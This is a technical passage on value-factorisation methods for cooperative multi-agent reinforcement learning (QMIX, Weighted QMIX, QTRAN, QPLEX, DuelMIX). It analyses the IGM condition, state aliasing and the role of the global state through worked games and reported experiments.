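Weighting does not always solve the problem. Suppose again that agent 1 ranks A first. In state 2 the best joint action is (B, A), and a heavy weight on it pulls the shared estimate for (A, A) and (B, A) up from 1 towards 4. Agent 2 then favours A even more strongly, and the team earns 1, as with QMIX. This happens with either weighting when α is small and the data cover all joint actions equally. The good result probably depended on which joint actions the agents tried most often during training.

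### When no utilities can satisfy IGM

A monotonic mixer can represent only some of the joint values that satisfy IGM, whereas an IGM-complete mixer can represent all of them and no others. Several later methods, such as QPLEX, aim to be IGM-complete. Even an IGM-complete mixer cannot represent the true joint value in the two-state game, because that value violates IGM.

The proof needs only two joint histories. Agent 1 has the same history, h_1, in both states, while agent 2 has history h_2 in state 1 and h_2′ in state 2.

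1. The game ends after one step, so the joint value of a joint action is simply its payoff.
2. At (h_1, h_2), the only best joint action is (A, A). IGM therefore requires A to have agent 1's highest utility at h_1.
3. At (h_1, h_2′), the only best joint action is (B, A). IGM therefore requires B to have agent 1's highest utility at h_1.
4. Agent 1 has one list of utilities at h_1, and A and B cannot each be the only highest entry.

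The same argument applies to any game in which some agent has the same local history in two joint histories, but none of its actions is part of a best joint action in both.

An IGM-complete mixer would still do better than QMIX in this game. With equal weights, its closest fit is exact in state 1. In state 2 its only errors are for (B, A) and one of agent 2's two good replies to A, say (A, B), which it estimates at about 2 each. Agent 2 then plays B in state 2 and the team earns the attainable average of 2, so the more expressive mixer can remove the factorisation loss here. But its predicted payoffs are 4 and 2, an average of 3, so the team would overvalue playing this game by 1 point at an earlier step, much as QMIX overvalued the prize game.

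It also matters whether the joint value depends on the state or on the joint history. Hong and colleagues based their proof about lossy factorisation on a joint value that depends on the state. If it depends on the histories alone, two states that look the same to every agent need not cause a conflict. Suppose that agent 2 could not see the state either. The joint value would then be the average of the two payoff tables:

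| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint actions are (A, A) and (B, A). IGM holds if and only if agent 1 gives A and B the same utility, above C, and agent 2 ranks A first. The team can earn at most 1 on average, but its utilities can still agree with its joint value. The conflict in the original game arises because agent 2 has information about agent 1's best action that agent 1 lacks.

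### When one action is good enough in every state

Aliased states do harm only when they call for different actions. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) makes this condition exact with its Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. A deterministic policy that always takes a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation, at least one action is valid in every state that produces that observation.

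The proof is short. A deterministic policy takes one action for each observation, so if the policy always acts validly, that action must be valid in every state that produces the observation. Conversely, if each observation has an action that is valid in all the states that produce it, a policy can take that action. Heng notes that the idea comes from older work on "perceptual aliasing" in reinforcement learning and on indistinguishable situations in distributed computing. The condition stays the same if "valid" means "within a given distance of the best value".

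In the two-state game, an action of agent 1 is valid if it belongs to the best joint action. The set of valid actions is {A} in state 1 and {B} in state 2. These sets share no action, so agent 1, which cannot tell the states apart, cannot always choose a valid one.

Heng also proves a limit for policies that choose at random. If k states look the same and no two of them share a valid action, the probability of a valid action in the worst of these states is at most 1/k. For agent 1 the limit is one half, which it reaches by playing A and B equally often. Agent 2's best reply is then A, and the team expects (4 − 2)/2 = 1 in each state. Compared with the deterministic policy, this raises the return in the worse state from 0 to 1 but lowers the average from 2 to 1. The worst-case bound is therefore of little use in deciding which policy a return-maximising team should learn.

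Heng's own experiments concern language models. In one, a model had to name the current value of a shared setting after three teams had changed and reverted it. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event that determined the value. When that event was hidden, the log was consistent with three values, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, whether it reasoned for longer, took majority votes or divided the work into roles. It solved all 40 again when given one added sentence stating the event.

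By the same reasoning, one bit from agent 2 would be enough to eliminate the information loss in the two-state game. But agents with a channel may not learn to send that bit. Zhou and colleagues report that NDQ, a value-factorisation method with learned messages, also failed on their game.

Checking each agent separately is not enough for a team. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both choose the victim's door and −10 if both choose the empty one, and it receives a penalty if they split up.

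If the rescuers' signals agree, both should enter the indicated door. If the signals differ, both doors are equally likely, and the rescuers should enter either one together. A rescuer that follows its own signal can therefore be part of a best joint action in both cases, but if both do so when the signals differ, they enter different doors. To satisfy IGM when the signals agree, each rescuer's utility must rank the door it was signalled higher. No utilities can therefore satisfy IGM at every joint history, even though each rescuer on its own passes the test of having a common valid action.

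The size of the information loss depends on the penalty. A planner that sees both signals earns 6 on average. With a penalty of −2, the best decentralised policy is to follow one's own signal, which earns

0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.32 × (−2) = 5.36.

The information loss is only 0.64. With a penalty of −20, following the signals earns −0.4. The rescuers do better by ignoring the signals and always entering the same door, which earns 0, so the information loss is 6. The signals are equally accurate in both versions. Agents that ignore their observations have not necessarily failed to learn, since doing so is the best they can do when the penalty is −20.

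### A game that needs only a short memory

An agent can also confuse states that its history would let it distinguish. In 2025, Kharrat, Fourati and colleagues, in *Latent Inference for Effective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, published a game that isolates this problem. Two agents each choose A, B or C at every step of a ten-step episode. The state moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, whatever the agents do. Most joint actions earn nothing, and the exceptions are:

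| Joint action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| (B, B) | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| (C, C) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both agents observe 0 in states 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. An agent that observes 0 cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart from that observation alone, but it can if it also uses the previous observation. The state is 1 if the previous observation was 1, and 2 if it was 0. The state can be ambiguous only on the first step of an episode, when there is no previous observation.

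A team that remembers one observation can play (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) in turn, earning 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 in each cycle, or 3 a step. A team without memory must treat states 1 and 2 alike. Playing (A, A) in both earns 4 − 1 = 3, playing (B, B) earns −2 + 1 = −1, and every other choice earns 0. Its best policy therefore earns 4 − 1 + 4 = 7 in each cycle, or 7/3 a step. The agents' histories contain everything they need, so the difference of 2/3 a step is not due to information loss.

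Kharrat and colleagues also chose the payoffs so that a monotonic mixer can represent each state's table exactly, so the form of the mixer is not an obstacle. In state 2, for instance, it is enough for both agents to rank B first, C second and A third. IGM also holds once the agents distinguish the states.

Kharrat and colleagues trained six existing methods on this game: QMIX, the two versions of Weighted QMIX, QPLEX, COLA and MA2E. They ran each method three times for 50,000 steps. COLA and MA2E add training signals meant to help agents cope with partial observability. The agents acted entirely at random during training so that they would try every joint action often. The discount factor was 0, so each estimate had to match only the immediate payoff.

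All six methods ranked the right joint action first in states 1 and 3, but none did in state 2. In that state, QMIX and MA2E estimated every joint action at 0.0, and the other four methods' estimates were all within 0.2 of zero. LIMARL, the paper's own method, trains agents to infer the state from their histories. It valued (B, B) at 0.8 in state 2 and ranked it first.

QMIX's flat estimates are what one would expect from agents that cannot tell state 2 from state 1. State 1 teaches both agents to rank A first, C second and B third. If they keep this ranking in state 2, the mixer has to give (A, A) the highest value and (B, B) the lowest, but the payoff is −1 for (A, A), 1 for (B, B) and 0 for every other pair. The closest monotonic fit is 0 everywhere. Kharrat and colleagues report only joint estimates, not the agents' utilities, so the flat tables do not show which actions the agents would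 choose. If the agents kept their ranking from state 1, they would play (A, A) and earn 7/3 a step, the same as a team with no memory.

Kharrat and colleagues attribute the failures to partial observability, but QMIX's agents in this experiment had recurrent networks, which can easily remember one binary observation. The previous section called this kind of error unused information.

The training signal may have been too weak for the networks to learn to remember. In state 2, a flat estimate of 0 has a mean squared error of 2/9, or about 0.22. The best flat estimate in state 1 has an error of about 2.2, so correcting the estimates there reduces the error about ten times as much. QMIX may weaken the signal further, because the mixer's weights scale the gradient that reaches each agent. A mixer that flattens its estimates in state 2 brings these weights close to zero, so the agents' networks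 receive almost no gradient from the state they need to learn to recognise.

Giving each agent its last two observations as a direct input would test this explanation. If QMIX then ranked (B, B) first in state 2, that would mean it had failed because its agents had not learned what to remember. Training the original agents for much longer than 50,000 steps would show whether they eventually learn this.

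## What the mixing network gains from seeing the global state

In the last game, QMIX's agents failed to recognise the state from their histories. QMIX's mixer normally receives the state directly during training, but the theory of these methods mostly omits it. In their journal paper on QMIX, Rashid and colleagues define IGM for a joint value Q(h, a), but their loss trains a different function, Q(h, s, a). In the example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the QMIX mixer takes only the agents' utilities and the state as inputs. Baisero and colleagues point out the same mismatch in Pymarl and JaxMARL, two popular code libraries.

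### When nobody can see what the best action depends on

A variant of the prize game shows why the mismatch could matter. The prize is still in the left box 60% of the time, but now neither agent can see it. The penalty for opening the wrong box is 20 points, and agent 1 can also walk away.

| Agent 1's action | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left box | 10 | −20 | −2 |
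| Open the right box | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 should walk away. But suppose a learner estimates Q(h, s, a) perfectly and then picks the best action separately in each state. It will always pick a box, because walking away is never the best action once the state is known. Its training target for the previous step will also be wrong, because it takes the average of the maxima instead of the maximum of the averages:

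Σ_s P(s | h) × max over a of Q(h, s, a) = 10

max over a of Σ_s P(s | h) × Q(h, s, a) = 0

The first number is what a team that could see the prize would earn.

Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the condition to allow for this. Their *history-state IGM* requires that

argmax over a of Σ_s P(s | h) × Q(h, s, a) = ( argmax over a_1 of Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax over a_N of Q_N(h_N, a_N) ).

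The joint value on the left is now an average over the states possible given the joint history. In the example, walking away has the highest average, so it must also have the highest of agent 1's utilities.

The averaging covers only information that no agent has. In the original prize game, agent 2 sees the prize, so the joint history determines the state and the sum has a single term. The corrected condition still requires agent 1 to open a different box in each state, which it cannot do.

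### Why QMIX satisfies the corrected condition

QMIX's mixer depends on the state, but its utilities do not. The proof by Marchesini and colleagues rests on this difference:

1. Fix a joint history h. Each agent computes its utilities from h_i alone, so its highest-ranked action â_i is the same in every state that is possible given h.
2. Take any one of these states, s. The state changes the mixer's weights, but they can never be negative. By the argument in the first section, Q(h, s, â) ≥ Q(h, s, a) for every joint action a.
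3. Multiply both sides by P(s | h) and add up over the states. The inequality still holds, so â also has the highest average value.

The learner does not need to know P(s | h), because the argument holds for any probabilities. The maximum in the training target falls on the same joint action in every state, so the average of the maxima equals the maximum of the averages. The target therefore no longer assumes that the agents can see the state.

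Marchesini and colleagues conclude that giving QMIX the state introduces no additional bias. Their proof establishes this only for the consistency between the utilities and the learned joint value, so it does not show that training produces equally good utilities with and without the state.

The prize variant is a counterexample. Suppose that training samples agent 1's three actions equally often. Without the state, the mixer can only fit the averages of −2, −8 and 0, so agent 1 learns to walk away. With the state, the mixer fits each column of the table separately, but agent 1 must have one ranking for both. The squared errors for the two best rankings are:

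| Agent 1's ranking | Error, prize on the left | Error, prize on the right | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, walk away, right | 0 | 466.7 | 186.7 |
| Walk away, left, right | 50 | 450 | 210 |

The first ranking fits better because it matches the more likely state exactly. When the prize is on the right, this ranking reverses the correct order, and the closest fit gives every action −3.33. Agent 1 therefore opens the left box, and the team loses 2 points on average, even though the mixer's estimate for this choice is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3.33) = 4.67. History-state IGM still holds, because the learned values also rank the left box first on average.

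This result depends on exploration. If 90% of the samples came from opening the left box and the rest were evenly split, the closest fit would rank walking away first. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the mixer's restricted form causes its own bias, and the example shows that the state can make that bias worse.

### Why the proof does not cover Weighted QMIX

The proof applies to Weighted QMIX's monotonic mixer but not to its second, unrestricted network, whose mixer takes the state and the utilities as ordinary inputs. That network's best joint action can change with the state, so the second step of the proof fails.

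The method still avoids the error of maximising separately in each state, because it uses the agents' utilities to select the joint action in the target. If walking away has the highest utility for agent 1 in the prize variant, the target is 0 rather than 10.

Hidden information can still affect learning through the weights in the loss. In the central version, Rashid and colleagues give a sample full weight if its target is higher than the unrestricted network's value for the agents' current choice *in the same state*. If agent 1's current choice is to walk away, a sample in which it opens the left box gets full weight when the prize is there and only the smaller weight α when it is not. The loss therefore weights gains more heavily than losses, although agent 1 cannot tell in advance which it will get.

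The optimistic version has a similar problem. With α = 0.1 and no state in the mixer, it assigns 8.1 to the left box, 6.1 to the right box and 0 to walking away, so Agent 1 opens the left box and loses 2 points on average. If the mixer receives the state, the closest fit still ranks the left box first for every α, as long as training samples the actions equally often. The theorem that a small enough α recovers the best joint action therefore does not extend to this game.

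Marchesini and colleagues noted that the original proofs assume full observability and that they knew of no extension without this assumption. They also noted that their own proof did not work for Weighted QMIX, but they did not give a counterexample.

### What QPLEX loses with state-only weights

QPLEX, which the next section describes, splits each agent's utility into the value of its best action and the advantage of the action it took. It rescales these parts with positive weights and sums them. Whatever the state, positive weights don't change which of an agent's actions has zero advantage, so QPLEX satisfies history-state IGM for the same reason as QMIX.

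However, QPLEX is supposed to be IGM-complete, and the proof of this lets the weights and offsets depend on the joint history. The usual code computes them from the state instead. For the agents' best joint action, the joint value is then

Σ_i [ w_i(s) × V_i(h_i) + b_i(s) ],

where V_i is the value of agent i's best action, w_i is a positive weight and b_i is an offset. In any one state, this is a sum of separate terms for each agent, much as in VDN.

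A two-light version of the game shows what this sum cannot represent. Each agent saw its light one step ago, and the lights have since gone out and left no trace in the state. The agents' current actions have no effect, but at the next step each agent will name the colour it saw, and the team will earn 4 points if the colours match.

Ignoring discounting, the team's current value is 4 if the agents remember the same colour and 0 if they do not. The state is the same in both cases, so the weights and offsets are too. As in the earlier game, the two matching pairs of colours must have the same total value as the two mixed pairs, but the correct totals are 8 and 0, so no choice of weights can represent this joint value. The joint value still satisfies IGM, because every action is equally good. Offsets that depend on the joint history could represent it.

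A joint value has to describe what happens under the team's current policy, which may be poor during training, so the example is relevant even though a good team would agree to name the same colour every time. The agents' histories affect the future by influencing their actions, even when the state contains everything else that matters.

There are two ways to restore completeness. Marchesini and colleagues proposed DuelMIX, which combines the agents' values using weights that depend on all of those values and on the state. Baisero and colleagues analysed their own method, QFIX, with weights that receive both the joint history and the state. They proved that its average over states can represent any joint value that satisfies IGM, apart from degenerate cases. The method is complete because the weights receive the history. In the proof, the weights ignore the state, which Baisero and colleagues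 say "appears to be a severe misuse" of it.

Baisero and colleagues also state that QFIX with state-only weights is not IGM-complete, but give no counterexample. The lights example is a counterexample, because state-only QFIX cannot represent that value either. They still used the state-only version in their experiments, to match the other methods' code, and remark that such versions often perform well.

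### Replacing the state with noise or zeros

Early evidence supported using the state. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues tested a version of QMIX without hypernetworks, whose mixer had the same learned weights in every state, and a version of VDN with an added state-dependent term. From these and other comparisons, they concluded in 2020 that QMIX needs both the state and a flexible mixer to perform consistently across tasks.

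Marchesini and colleagues questioned this by keeping each method's mixer but replacing the state with either random numbers between 0 and 1 or a vector of zeros. With zeros, a hypernetwork can output only learned constants, so the QMIX mixer again has the same weights in every situation. With random numbers, the weights vary, but the variation carries no information about the state.

The experiment used SMACLite, a version of SMAC that needs less computing power. The return runs from 0, when the team does no damage, to 20, when it defeats every enemy. Marchesini and colleagues tested four methods on three maps, with ten runs for each setting. They first kept the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, that they had chosen for the versions with the state. They then searched for new hyperparameters for QMIX and QPLEX without the state, and reported the results on one map, 5s10z, where each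 side has five Stalkers and ten Zealots.

| Method and map | State | Random noise | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 11.4 ± 0.9 |
| QMIX, 7sz | 16.7 ± 1.9 | 12.7 ± 0.3 | 12.0 ± 0.6 |
| QMIX, 5s10z | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 8.0 ± 0.2 |
| QMIX, 5s10z, tuned | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 0.1 |
| QPLEX, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 17.4 ± 2.7 | 13.9 ± 1.2 | 14.4 ± 1.2 |
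| QPLEX, 7sz | 16.3 ± 3.2 | 14.1 ± 0.8 | 12.5 ± 1.0 |
| QPLEX, 5s10z | 16.4 ± 2.4 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 17.1 ± 0.3 |
| QPLEX, 5s10z, tuned | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

Most of the state's apparent benefit to QMIX on the 5s10z map came from hyperparameters that suited the version with the state. Before tuning, QMIX scored 6.6 points lower with noise in place of the state, and 7.8 points lower with zeros. After tuning, the differences were only 1.3 and 1.1 points. An experiment that removes the state without retuning can therefore greatly overstate how much the state matters.

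The evidence that QPLEX does better without the state is weaker. The paper does not define the ± figures in its tables, but its learning curves show standard errors. If the tables do too, QPLEX's gain of 2.1 points when zeros replace the state has a standard error of about 2.2 and could easily be due to chance. If the figures are standard deviations across the ten runs, the gain is about three times its standard error.

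The tuned results also come only from 5s10z, the one map of the three on which untuned QPLEX did at least as well without the state as with it. On the other two maps, it lost between 2.2 and 3.8 points without the state, and nobody knows whether tuning would have recovered them. Across all four methods and three maps, the untuned version with the state had the highest average return in nine of the twelve cases. Three battles from one game are a small sample.

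Marchesini and colleagues suggest two reasons why the state might not be needed. One is that the state averages out, so it is unclear whether the methods use any information from it. But the proof shows only that the state cannot change which joint action is best for given utilities. The state can still change the estimated values, and therefore the training targets. It also changes the size of the gradient each agent receives, as in the worked example from Fetch, where one agent's weight was three times the other's.

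They also suggest that a varying input encourages exploration by adding noise to the joint estimates. This cannot explain the results with zeros, which add no noise. After tuning, QMIX and QPLEX both scored slightly higher with zeros than with random numbers.

Judging by the small games, giving the mixer the state should help when aliased states call for the same action. In the original game with two lights, the state determines the 4-point bonus, so it improves the targets without changing how any agent ranks its actions. In the prize variant, the hidden state reverses which of the two boxes is better, and giving it to the mixer leads agent 1 to a worse choice. An experiment could vary how often aliased states call for different actions and check whether the benefit of the state shrinks as this becomes more common.

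The experiment also does not test giving the mixer the joint history, which is the alternative that the theory supports. The noise and zero inputs show what happens when the mixer has no information beyond the utilities, but not whether histories would be better than the state. A later section on attention covers that question.

### Critics that receive the state

A similar question arises in actor-critic learning, where an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their value. In the asymmetric version, the critic can use the state even if the actor cannot, because only the actor is needed after training.

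Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analysed what the critic gains from the state s. They considered a single agent that keeps a limited summary z of its history, such as its latest observation. An ordinary critic estimates Q(z, a), and an asymmetric one estimates Q(s, z, a).

Their example has a treasure behind the left door and a tiger behind the right. An agent in front of a door can see which door it is, but both rooms are dark. An agent that enters a room never leaves, and the treasure room gives 1 point at every step. The agent remembers only its latest observation. It is equally likely to start at either door or in either room, and it always chooses to enter.

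With a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room 0. The left door is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door 0. But the ordinary critic has only one value for "dark", the average of 5. Temporal-difference learning uses that value in the targets for both doors, so it estimates each at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A critic that receives the state has a separate value for each room, so it correctly estimates the doors at 9 and 0.

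Lambrechts and colleagues proved upper limits on the critic's error after a finite amount of training. Both limits include terms for the length of training, for the critic's restricted form and for differences between the situations it samples and those it uses in its targets. The ordinary critic's limit has an additional term for aliasing. With one-step targets, this term is

2/(1 − γ) × ‖ E[ Σ_k γ^k × d_k ] ‖,

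where d_k is the distance at step k between two sets of probabilities for the state, one given the full history and the other given only the summary. The double bars denote a type of average over starting situations. If the summary keeps everything the history reveals about the state, d_k is zero and the term disappears. With an asymmetric critic, it disappears whatever the summary leaves out.

The term shows where the error comes from but is of little use for estimating its size. At the treasure door, d_k is one half at every step after the first, so the sum is 4.5. Multiplying this by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 gives 90, although the actual error is 4.5 and no value in this game exceeds 10.

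Giving the critic the state can also increase one source of error. The method fits the change in the actor's policy to the critic's advantages, but the actor's part of the fit can depend only on z and a. In the prize variant, an asymmetric critic values the left box at 10 or −20, whereas the actor can have only one preference for it. The spread of these values around their average of −2 remains as an error in the fit. An ordinary critic would estimate −2 directly and leave no spread. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that this residual error can be larger with the state, even if the critic is a complete table of values. Their error bounds therefore do not prove that an asymmetric critic always leads to a better policy. The analysis also assumes linear networks and a fixed rule for updating the summary, whereas most agents learn what to remember.

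These results do not carry over directly to QMIX. A critic evaluates actions that the actor has chosen, so its values can depend on the state in any way. QMIX builds its joint value from the utilities that choose the actions, so, unlike an asymmetric critic, it could not represent the correct values in the prize game even with access to the state.

The unrestricted network in Weighted QMIX is closer to an asymmetric critic because it receives the state and the agents' histories, and evaluates a joint action chosen using the agents' utilities. It could therefore reduce aliasing errors in the targets, as long as the weights in the loss do not favour actions that succeed only because of something the agents cannot see.

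A team's critic also needs more than the state and one agent's summary. In the game where the lights have gone out, the team's value depends on whether both agents remember the same colour, so the critic needs both agents' summaries to estimate it correctly.

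## Corrections that transform joint or individual values

Like Weighted QMIX, QTRAN has an unrestricted joint network, but it has no monotonic mixer. Its utilities have to match the joint network only at the best joint action. QPLEX, DuelMIX and QFIX instead use mixers that always satisfy IGM, and rescale the agents' values so that the mixer can represent more joint value functions. One recent paper argues that the mixer needs no constraint.

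### QTRAN

Son and colleagues start from VDN's sum of utilities but do not require it to equal the joint value everywhere. Let ā be the joint action that combines each agent's highest-ranked action. Their theorem states that the utilities satisfy IGM if

Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + D(h) = Q(h, a) for a = ā, and

Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + D(h) ≥ Q(h, a) for every other joint action a,

where D(h) = max over a of Q(h, a) − Σ_i Q_i(h_i, ā_i).

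The proof is one line:

Q(h, ā) = Σ_i Q_i(h_i, ā_i) + D(h) ≥ Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + D(h) ≥ Q(h, a).

The first inequality holds because ā maximises every utility, and the second is the theorem's condition. The sum may therefore overestimate poor joint actions by a wide margin, as long as none of them has a higher sum than ā.

Son and colleagues call D(h) a state value and use it to correct for partial observability. In the game with two lights, D(h) adds the points that no sum of utilities could. If the utilities are 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, D(h) is 4 when the lights match and 0 when they differ.

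D(h) depends on the joint history but not on the actions, so it can correct an offset shared by all joint actions but cannot change their ranking. QTRAN corrects rankings through its inequality constraint, which means the utilities do not have to fit the payoffs of poor joint actions.

The theorem also has a partial converse, which states that utilities satisfying IGM meet its conditions after suitable rescaling. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, if each agent's utility for B is 10 below its utility for A, the sum puts (B, B) 20 points below (A, A). The true gap is only 8, so the inequality fails. Multiplying every utility by 0.4 shrinks the summed gap to 8 and satisfies the inequality. Baisero and colleagues object that the converse proves only that some rescaling works, not that the conditions are necessary. They are right, so QTRAN's training penalises the original utilities even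 though they already select the best pair.

QTRAN trains three kinds of network together: the agents' utility networks, a joint network for Q(h, a) and a network for D(h). Each agent's network outputs a list of features, and the last two networks take the sum of these lists across agents as input instead of the histories themselves. This keeps the networks small when there are many agents but, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, it reduces their expressive power somewhat. The sum can still contain the information needed for the lights game. If an agent's feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, the sum is 1 when the lights differ and 0 or 2 when they match, and a network can learn to map these sums to the right offsets.

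Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- L_td = ( Q(h, a) − y )², with the target y = r + γ × Q⁻(h′, ā′), trains the joint network.
- L_opt = ( Σ_i Q_i(h_i, ā_i) + D(h) − Q(h, ā) )² enforces the equality at the agents' greedy joint action.
- L_nopt = ( min[ Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + D(h) − Q(h, a), 0 ] )² penalises the sampled joint action only if the sum underestimates it.

The joint network stays fixed in the last two losses, so the utilities adapt to the joint value. L_opt evaluates the greedy joint action at every step, whether or not the agents took it, because that exact combination rarely appears in the data while agents explore.

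None of this helps when information is missing. In the original prize game, suppose that the joint network has learned the payoffs exactly and that agent 1 ranks the left box first. When the prize is on the right, L_opt lowers the left box's total towards 0 and L_nopt raises the right box's total towards 10. Together they lower agent 1's utility for the left box and raise its utility for the right one. When the prize is on the left, both conditions already hold, so neither loss reverses these changes until the ranking flips. The same conflict then arises with the boxes reversed, so agent 1 never settles on a box, although always opening the left one would earn 6 on average and always opening the right one only 4. The training targets are more accurate because the joint network evaluates the action that agent 1 would actually take. The target for always opening the left box would average the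 correct 6, whereas QMIX's estimate was 8.

QTRAN's joint network estimated every payoff to within about 0.02 in the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, and its agents found the best joint action in all 310 of the random three-by-three games. However, the agents in these games have nothing to observe, so Son and colleagues could set D(h) to zero and let the utilities supply any offset. Their resource-sharing task, Gaussian Squeeze, is also fully observable. These results support the inequality, but they provide no evidence for D(h), the term that is supposed to correct for partial observability.

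The inequality constrains the utilities only loosely. In a game with 21 actions per agent, QTRAN's sum was nearly as high for every joint action as for the best one, so a small error could change an agent's choice. A second version, QTRAN-alt, tightens the condition. For each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, the sum must be exact for at least one of that agent's actions. In predator-prey with four predators and a penalty of 1.5, the basic version never reached a positive reward in 10 million steps, while QTRAN-alt's score kept rising.

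*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that QTRAN learned two small payoff tables almost perfectly but performed poorly on larger tasks, namely StarCraft battles and simulated football. *QPLEX* (2020) had already warned that methods that relax IGM risk instability. QTRAN imposes its conditions through penalties, so it guarantees IGM only if those penalties reach zero, which seldom happens in a large game with approximate networks.

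### Transforming each agent's utility

A method can also correct each utility separately before the mixer combines them. A network with information from the whole team converts agent i's local score into one that fits the team's situation:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) → g_i( Q_i(h_i, a_i), h ).

If g_i always increases with the agent's utility, it can change the offset and scale of the utilities at every joint history, but it preserves the ranking of actions, so the agent's best action stays the best. In the lights game, g_i could add 4 points to agent 1's score whenever the lights match, which serves the same purpose as D(h) in QTRAN.

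If g_i may also be decreasing, it can make the joint value exact without improving the agent's choices. Suppose agent 1 in the prize game has a utility of 10 for the left box and 0 for the right. Let g_1 leave a utility x unchanged when the prize is on the left and replace it with 10 − x when the prize is on the right. The transformed utilities match the payoffs in both states, and the training error is zero. But g_1 relies on agent 2's observation, so agent 1 cannot use it during play and still opens the left box every time, earning 6 on average. IGM no longer holds either, because the joint value is highest for the right box whenever the prize is there. A target that takes the maximum of this joint value would be 10.

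An increasing transformation therefore leaves a ranking error in place, and a decreasing one can hide that error from the loss.

### QPLEX

*QPLEX* splits each agent's utility into the value of its best action, V_i(h_i), and the advantage of the action taken, A_i(h_i, a_i). It rescales both with an increasing transformation and then weights the advantages a second time. The joint value is

Q(h, a) = Σ_i [ w_i(h) × V_i(h_i) + b_i(h) ] + Σ_i λ_i(h, a) × w_i(h) × A_i(h_i, a_i).

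The weights w_i and λ_i are positive, and the offsets b_i can have either sign. The first sum does not depend on the actions, so it can correct offsets. The second sum is zero when every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise, which ensures IGM.

QPLEX can represent more than QMIX because λ_i depends on the joint action. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, suppose each agent's advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If agent 2 alone switches from A to B, the payoff falls by 20, so its weight for (A, B) must be 20. If both agents play B, the payoff is only 8 below the best, which a weight of 4 for each agent reproduces. If A has the highest individual value for both agents, a monotonic mixer cannot assign (B, B) a higher value than (A, B).

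Baisero and colleagues criticise the formula as needlessly complicated. Each advantage has two positive weights where one would be enough, and only λ_i gives QPLEX its extra range. They also found that QPLEX's statement of IGM in terms of advantages allows a joint action to be worse than the best one even when every agent's part of it has zero advantage. The formula itself does not allow this, so the method is unaffected.

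Hu and colleagues trained QPLEX on a version of the same game with a best payoff of 12. It correctly estimated the value of (A, A) as 12.0 but estimated (B, B) as −44.4 instead of 0. The agents usually took their greedy actions, so they rarely played (B, B) once both preferred A. This shortage of data is a more likely cause of the error than the monotonic constraint in QPLEX to which Hu and colleagues attribute it, because suitable weights would let QPLEX fit this table exactly. The error did not harm the agents' behaviour, since both still ranked A first.

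### DuelMIX

In QPLEX, V_i is the largest of an agent's utilities. In DuelMIX, Marchesini and colleagues instead had each agent's network output V_i separately, alongside an advantage for each action. The network subtracts the largest advantage from all of them, so the best action has an advantage of zero. The agent chooses its action from the advantages alone. Every training step updates V_i directly, whichever action the agent took. Earlier work with single agents found that this helps when only a few actions matter.

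DuelMIX also changes how the agents' values combine:

V(h, s) = Σ_i w′_i(h, s) × V_i(h_i, s).

Here V_i(h_i, s) is agent i's value after state-dependent rescaling. The weights w′_i depend on the state and on all the agents' rescaled values, so DuelMIX can represent the value of the game where the lights have gone out. The weights may be negative because V does not affect which action is best.

DuelMIX cannot represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, although Marchesini and colleagues claim that it can. Its weights on the advantages still depend only on the state and the joint action. Suppose that, after the lights have gone out, agent 1 can end the game and lose 1 point. If it continues, the agents name the colours they saw, so continuing is worth 4 points when the colours match and 0 when they differ. Continuing is always best, and IGM holds. Ending the game is worse by 5 points when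 the colours match and by 1 point when they differ. DuelMIX computes this difference from the state, the joint action and agent 1's own history, which are all the same whether agent 2 remembers red or green, so it cannot represent both differences.

The main test of DuelMIX under partial observability was Box Pushing, where two agents on a grid of size 30 see only the cell in front of them. Either agent can push a small box alone, but the point of the task is to move the large box, which both must push together. With VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and the related method Qatten, the agents wandered for a few steps before one of them pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, both agents went straight to small boxes and pushed them to the goal at the same time. DuelMIX earned a higher return, averaged over ten runs, but Marchesini and colleagues do not describe its agents moving the large box.

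DuelMIX differs from QPLEX in both the agents' separate value output and the richer combination of values, so the result does not show which change helped. To see what the value output had learned, Marchesini and colleagues measured how strongly it responded to each part of the input. DuelMIX's output responded mostly to the agents' positions and the nearby boxes, while QPLEX's responded about equally to every part. But they had to retrain the agents with full observations for this test, so the comparison does not explain the improvement under partial observability.

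### QFIX

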